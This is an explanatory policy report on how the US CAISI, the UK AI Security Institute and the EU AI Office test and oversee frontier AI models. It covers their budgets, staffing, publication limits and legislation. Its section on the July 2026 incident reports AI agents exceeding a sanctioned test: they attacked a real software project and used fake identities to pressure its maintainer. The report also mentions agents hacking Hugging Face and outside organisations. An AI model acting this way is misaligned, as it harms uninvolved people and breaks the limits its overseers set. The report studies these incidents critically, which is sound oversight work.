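The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the only civilian office in the United States whose main job is to test advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. CAISI relies on its technical staff and on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. Unlike the FDA, it can't keep a product off the market, and unlike a bank examiner, it has no right to inspect a company's records.

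### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate towards national security risks and foreign AI in June 2025, and it became CAISI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order on "super intelligence" on 29 September. After that order, the office's official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Nearly all of its record dates from before this latest name change.

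According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office helps write guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for hidden flaws and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last duty is odd for a testing laboratory, because an office that defends American AI companies against foreign regulators could find it awkward to publish a damaging result about one of them.

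### What an evaluation involves

CAISI depends on agreements with companies for early access to models. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, covered major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Companies benefit too, because government staff may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they don't, and because being tested is good publicity. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the work as a way to build public trust.

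In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

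The second exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would usually be harder.

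CAISI gets some of its tests from outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions concern processes that a chemist could use for beneficial or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale sells testing to private companies as well as governments, so CAISI needs staff who can check Scale's work.

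### No statute and no power over releases

If CAISI finds that an unreleased model gives a novice real help with making a nerve agent, it can warn the developer and tell other officials, but it can't order the developer to hold the model back. A developer that expects a bad result can also decline the test, because no law requires it to hand over the model.

CAISI has no statute of its own either. Lutnick could change its mission without a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could change it again. By comparison, the administration can cut the FDA's staff, but it can't abolish the requirement that device makers seek clearance.

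Companies may show their models to a laboratory earlier, and answer its questions more openly, if it has no power to punish them. But that only helps the public if somebody with power then uses what the laboratory learned.

### Money and staff

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is this year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

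The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it. The tasks include building evaluations, running them on new domestic and foreign models, and shaping international standards. A reduced version, with basic evaluations and little contact with industry, would cost $26 million.

The think tank estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers or contractors.

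The $84 million figure comes from advocates of a larger CAISI, and the Action Plan only recommends these tasks. Congress could reasonably drop some of them, such as running AI hackathons. But the president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, slightly more than the reduced version would cost. The request also predates the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the think tank describes as a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks.

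Transformer reports that CAISI's technical talent is widely considered among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But such people are hard to keep. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". That might work for running evaluations, but constant turnover would make it hard for the office to retain knowledge of why earlier models failed.

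### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House removed Burns because of his ties to Anthropic.

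A former employee of a company that CAISI tests has a conflict of interest. But officials must have known where Burns had worked when they chose him, and they could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one, so if the White House rules out candidates from whichever company it is quarrelling with, it will have fewer experts to choose from.

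Chris Fall replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department took down part of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

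A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the process. The NSA director must also consult certain named officials before deciding that a particular model is covered, but none of them are from Commerce.

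The NSA is a reasonable choice for part of this work because it knows how foreign governments break into networks and can build tests from secret information. The Treasury's role makes some sense too, since banks are obvious targets. But the order that moved the testing to these agencies doesn't give them the powers that CAISI lacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, that the review could be too short to find the risks, and that the order relies on existing funds.

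### Mythos and Fable

Later that month the government nevertheless restricted two frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Transformer describes the measure as an export control. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, which may explain the citizenship restriction.

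So the government did have a way to stop access to a model, through export officials in the Commerce Department. CAISI's testers work in the same department, under the same secretary, so a combined design should be able to pass findings from testers to enforcers here if it can do so anywhere.

Transformer's account suggests that CAISI's findings had little effect. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the article attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also had a marginal role when the administration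 delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This account is one publication's reconstruction and relies partly on unnamed sources. A test result can influence a decision even if the person who produced it isn't at the meeting. But the public has no way to check whether CAISI's evidence persuaded anyone to restrict the models or restore access, and the affected companies can't easily tell what they would have to fix to avoid the same treatment next time.

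CAISI's findings have been more useful to developers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI credited the testing with insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities. More recently, Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, so this does not measure its detection rate, but it is a poor sign for an office in the same country as these companies.

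Access was also uneven inside the government. The Institute for Progress says that CISA, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still lacked access to the first version of Mythos weeks after its release.

### Should the results be secret?

Executive Order 14409 justifies closer government involvement on the grounds that advanced AI creates national security concerns that agencies have to handle together. There is a good case for keeping some test results secret, because criminals could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking ability which model to use and where its safeguards fail. Tests also stop working if developers can train models on them. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government needs questions that are new to the models.

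However, evaluators can keep test questions secret and still publish the scores. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director. He agreed that the NSA's expertise is critical and asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the agency (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help outside researchers and AI companies understand new models, and pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

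The halt was not complete. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the Kimi K3 results followed six days later. Both models are Chinese, and there is a security argument for treating them differently from American companies' private models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one the developer lets the public run for themselves, can get around its safeguards, so a report that the safeguards are weak gives attackers little help. A report about a flaw in an American company's private model would help attackers until the company fixed it.

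That argument supports a delay of weeks or months while the company fixes the problem, but not permanent silence. If the office publishes only the flaws of Chinese models, American customers will hear much less about the models that most of them use. Publicity also matters more to CAISI than it would to a regulator. CAISI could not fine a company or delay a release, so a public report was the main pressure it could apply.

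### Since July

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after the administration chose him. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though The Hill reported that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head while continuing to run NIST. PYMNTS notes that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

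That same week, a disclosure by OpenAI, rather than a government test, revealed that one of the company's models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA responded to such incidents with ten recommended practices for developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that companies monitor their AI agents, be ready to shut them down, and notify the government when something goes wrong. All ten practices are voluntary, so companies can choose not to report incidents.

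In early October, Trump announced a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that CAISI still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about research is a little too broad, because CAISI still publishes its methods, though the public sees far less of its findings. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

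Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention. Both could be right. CAISI had no say in the important decisions in June, and access to the White House might change that. But an informal arrangement is a bad way to provide that access, because there may be no record of who asked for a finding to be softened.

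### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would change

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to put CAISI into law. The House science committee unanimously approved his bill in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would address some of the problems of 2026 but not others.

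| Problem | Under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Commerce can rewrite the mission | The law sets out the duties, but expires after five years |
| Others make decisions without CAISI | The director joins White House policy processes on AI and can write directly to the National Security Council |
| Companies pay experts more | CAISI can hire up to 15 people outside normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary |
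| Small budget | Congress authorises $20 million a year |
| The White House can remove the head | No protection from dismissal |
| Officials can block publication | The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to |
| Developers can refuse tests | Agreements stay voluntary |
| CAISI can't delay a release | The law gives it no regulatory or enforcement power |

The director's place in White House discussions is probably the most valuable change, but it might not have made much difference to the decision on Mythos and Fable. It applies to formal processes convened by the president's staff, and advisers who want to avoid the director can still talk to one another outside them. The director's right to publish is also fairly weak if the director can be fired for using it.

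More surprisingly, the draft would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gives CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. If a company told CAISI that its model sometimes recommends dangerous drug doses, the FDA might be unable to act on that information and have to discover the problem itself. The clause would encourage companies to be frank with CAISI, but it would also keep regulators who could order a fix from using what the companies disclose.

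The funding is also modest. Obernolte told the July hearing that CAISI would probably need close to $100 million a year. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrawn it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. Even that sum is only an authorisation, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

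*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a stronger version of CAISI, called "CAISI+", with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million and a director who could warn the president directly. It also recommends that the White House study whether the office needs legal power to demand documents and access to models. The unfinished Great American AI Act would give CAISI a role in licensing outside auditors.

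As of early December, the full House did not appear to have voted on Obernolte's narrower bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

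## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute beside existing regulators

British regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but does not regulate companies. If a company misuses personal data to build a chatbot, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers AI on social media, and bank supervisors expect certain banks to make a named senior manager accountable for their models. No regulator is specifically responsible for supervising companies that train general-purpose models and sell them to others.

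### How Britain ended up with both

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the arrangement through several governments that preferred existing regulators to new ones. In 2019 ministers proposed a new regulator for online harms but later gave the work to Ofcom. The National AI Strategy of 2021 kept AI with existing regulators too. In a 2022 policy paper, the government asked those regulators to concentrate on high risks, to prefer guidance to new burdens, and to regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. Regulating by use makes sense for many products, because the same image-recognition software might sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and only the second use needs a medical regulator.

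The government admitted in 2021 that regulators working separately might contradict one another or impose overlapping demands on the same firm. Four of them, including Ofcom and the ICO, had set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 to share good practice and avoid duplication. The forum can help regulators agree, but it can't give them new authority over model developers.

That gap became harder to ignore after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Rishi Sunak's government responded by setting up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A minister told Parliament that the team worked on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Bias and discrimination remained the responsibility of other teams and regulators.

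### No AI law in 2026

Parliament had not changed this division of labour by early December 2026. On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release.

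The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to legislate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the government's planned bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and move AISI to arm's length from ministers. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that a member of the House of Lords was still asking for a statutory footing for the government's AI principles in June 2026.

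The government has yet to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen rules for essential services such as health and energy and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers are considering whether the bill's rules could also cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Without that change, a hospital might have to report an attack by an AI agent while the agent's developer did not.

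The other is a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors to it. Private member's bills rarely become law without government support.

### Getting hold of the models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. Developers agreed to do this at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but by the following May some had not. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee found the institute had been unable to get certain models before release. According to Wired-Gov, the committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused.

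The arrangement came under more strain in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to selected US organisations without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). OpenAI let AISI test its Astra model, released the same week.

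Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that withholding its models would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

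The administration then backed down. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models early, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the interruption lasted 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

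A developer can finish a model and release it within weeks, so a seventeen-day interruption could take up most of the time available for testing.

A British statute would solve only part of this. Parliament could ban companies from selling a model in the UK until AISI had tested it, which would deal with a developer that simply didn't want to be tested. The ban would help less if the British and American governments gave a developer contradictory instructions. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, and an American company would probably follow its own government and delay its British release.

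### Tests, staff and money

Developers give AISI early access to their models and let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so its testers can see what a model could do for an attacker who got past the filters. AISI's cyber tests use simulated company networks like the one in the Kimi K3 exercise.

Other tests examine whether a model does what its developer and user intend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods and reports results from a model that its developer had not yet released. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. Outsiders can therefore repeat some of its work, at least on models they can access.

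In July, Transformer reported that CAISI has about a sixth of AISI's money and under a third of its staff, which implies that AISI's budget is just under $90 million a year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much AISI will get.

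In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what a frontier developer can offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has still been good at bringing top technical people into government. The expertise test also requires AISI to keep them, and the number who leave each year would be a clearer measure of that. AISI's leadership has already changed. It got an interim director in September 2025 and had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, by November 2026.

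Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers by setting requirements that a national accreditation body could use to certify firms. AISI knows enough to do this well, but it would then have a stake in the success of British testing firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in its case studies that regulators can become less effective when governments also ask them to promote an industry. AISI is not a regulator, but it could face a similar conflict if one of those firms did poor work.

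### What makes a developer fix a flaw?

AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite its parent department's annual report. The department has a reason to present its own institute as a success. In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the developers also credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities. This is better evidence, because a company gains little by crediting an outsider with finding flaws that didn't exist.

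Even so, the companies decide what to publish, and they may be more willing to describe flaws they have fixed than flaws they haven't. The documents also can't show what share of a model's flaws AISI finds. Estimating that would require comparing AISI's findings with an independent search of the same model. Several evaluators now examine the same frontier models, so the companies could publish this comparison.

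No British AI law obliges a developer to fix what AISI finds. The committee of MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, could only appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

Companies often have their own reasons to act on AISI's findings. A developer will probably want to fix a flaw that lets criminals take over a customer's AI agent, because it would otherwise lose business. The incentive is much weaker when a fix makes the product worse for paying customers, for example if a model would have to refuse many legitimate biologists to stop one dangerous user. AISI can argue for the change, warn ministers and perhaps publish its results, but the developer decides whether to make it.

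As with CAISI, developers may be more open with a laboratory that can't punish them. Ritchie and colleagues propose a separate, flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which would let AISI remain a laboratory. This seems better than turning AISI into a regulator, provided the new regulator has a right to see AISI's results.

### Advice to the Prime Minister

AISI has much better access to political leaders than CAISI had during the decisions on Mythos and Fable. Transformer reported in July that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that the institute worked with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

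In one example of how this can work, AISI's directors sent a letter of warning to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. The institute published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

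Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. He asked developers to cooperate with AISI but did not propose to compel them.

The public could read the warning and see what the prime minister did about it within a day, which was rarely possible with CAISI's findings in 2026. The drawback of this closeness is that AISI is part of the government it advises, and no statute protects its leaders or its right to publish. The November letter supported a policy the prime minister was about to announce, so it tested AISI's independence less than a finding that embarrassed him would.

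### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. An AI agent that was supposed to be attacking a simulated network had instead targeted a real open-source software project. It tried to get harmful code accepted and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found that agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people or organisations.

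| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong in this way. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which another investigator might have counted as a single event, so the total is less informative than it looks. The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so that success by permitted means appeared impossible to the agent.

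AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It later notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. It found no resulting real-world harm.

The institute acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, and that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and general security monitoring raised the alert three days after the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

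AISI also called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is too generous. The test revealed something important about Mythos 5, but it put strangers at risk who had never agreed to take part. AISI concedes that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them. AISI did not have the test under control, because it was depending on the caution of a software maintainer it had never contacted.

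AISI carried out the main investigation itself. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently. Anthropic did a separate analysis (AISI, 2026).

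These studies explain the model's conduct better than they explain the institute's. AISI and Anthropic both had an interest in the answer, since any fault in the model made the test design look less important, and vice versa. AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, but METR had apparently not published one by early December.

AISI did well on the first two parts of the standard that a responsible party needs a duty, the power to carry it out and something to lose. It accepted that containing its tests was its job, and it could have restricted the agents' internet access at any time. But the penalty for failure was mostly embarrassment and perhaps some loss of developers' trust. AISI answered for the incident as an organisation and named no official as responsible. Apart from the ministers it works for, no British authority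 has the specific job of supervising its tests.

AISI deserves credit for publishing a detailed account when no AI law required one. But this was voluntary disclosure, which the MPs think is inadequate for developers. If Parliament makes AI companies report serious incidents, exempting the government's own laboratory would be hard to justify.

### The sector regulators' record

Technical staff are spread unevenly among British regulators. Ofcom reported in 2024 that it had about 60 AI experts. Smaller regulators have much less to spend on AI experts, and no one regularly publishes a count across all regulators. The Tony Blair Institute judged that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI.

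In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. This sum, to be shared among all of them, was less than a sixth of what AISI appears to receive in one year. The comparison is a little unfair, since regulators also have their ordinary budgets and don't need to run expensive tests on frontier models. But they still need staff who can tell whether a company's explanation of its AI is true.

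Some gaps are in the law, so more staff would not fill them. Ritchie and colleagues call for defences against the misuse of AI tools that help design biological materials, and for updated legal frameworks on copyright, discrimination and AI agents. If an agent breaks a consumer-protection rule that no person told it to break, for example, a regulator has to decide whether to pursue the user, the company that sold the agent or the developer of the model inside it. For AI-generated misinformation, Ritchie and colleagues want further technical work before deciding how to respond.

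Existing powers have sometimes worked quite well. In 2023 the ICO investigated My AI, a chatbot that Snap had added to Snapchat, and issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks to children. Snap then carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. The ICO did not need an AI statute, because data protection law already required the assessment. But Snap had released the chatbot to British users months before the ICO acted.

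The case of Clearview AI went much more slowly. In May 2022 the ICO fined the American company about £7.5 million for collecting photographs of people in Britain from the internet to build a facial-recognition database. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. By then, more than three years after the fine, the ICO had still not collected the money.

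In other cases a regulator has to use whichever existing rule applies. In November 2025 Ofcom used the Online Safety Act to fine the operator of a website that made fake nude images with AI. The £50,000 fine was for failing to check that visitors were adults, and did not depend on any harm to the people in the images.

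## The European Union: the AI Office and national authorities

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, whereas Britain's AI minister can only ask a developer to hold one back. The Office's power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers any company putting AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 and runs it as part of its own administration, so the Office isn't an independent regulator. Some of its units promote AI in Europe while others enforce the Act.

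### Models and systems

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained core of a product, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A system is something people can use, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and lawful, supervise most AI systems. The strictest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices.

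| Power | AI Office, over general-purpose models | National authorities, over AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Documents and information from the developer (Article 91) | Documentation and training data; source code under some conditions (Article 74) |
| Evaluate | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so (Article 92) | Examine systems that seem dangerous or that the maker may have wrongly classed as low-risk (Articles 79 and 80) |
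| Order changes | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Require a fix, withdrawal or recall (Article 79) |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover (Article 101) | €35 million or 7 percent for banned practices; €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches; €7.5 million or 1 percent for misleading information (Article 99) |

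The higher figure applies to large companies, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for breaking the rules on models.

Developers don't need the Office's approval before they release a model, but they must notify it when they expect a model in training to become a "systemic risk" model, a class that the Act defines mainly by the computing power used in training. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also submit a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on their tests and safeguards (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Twenty-four companies have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused. The Office therefore gets information that the British and American institutes can't demand, although the developers write most of it themselves.

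In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and changed the division of authority between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office now has sole authority over most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect these companies' European premises, seal their records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. National authorities keep authority over certain sensitive systems, including those that banks and police forces provide.

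This makes sense, because a small country's product inspectors would struggle to investigate ChatGPT without understanding the model inside it. But a national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the law now has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, during which the company may update the product many times.

### What applies and what the EU postponed

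The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year it received information and held technical discussions with developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

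Transparency rules also took effect on 2 August. They should help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 2 December the EU added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The duties for high-risk systems, which make up much of the Act, don't apply yet. The July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system on the market by its deadline is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the duties by launching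 a system in November 2027 and not changing its design significantly.

The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. The Act's main rules for AI systems will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. This supports the worry that new oversight systems take a long time to build, even when, as here, the plan is to reuse many existing authorities.

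In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X's AI tool Grok over manipulated sexual images (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It acted under the Digital Services Act, an older law that governs online platforms. The AI Act's own ban on such systems started about ten months later.

### Information requests and a possible first case

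The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The Office titled them "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the July amendments, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, though any answer must be accurate. But a company can be fined for refusing a request about a model, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

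In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. The requests may have been among the August letters. The Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

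*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but a request for information comes before formal proceedings, and the Office had announced none by early December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

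Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents involving agents in a company's own tests, because the Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market. Excluding these incidents would leave a large gap, since some of the most dangerous behaviour may appear before release.

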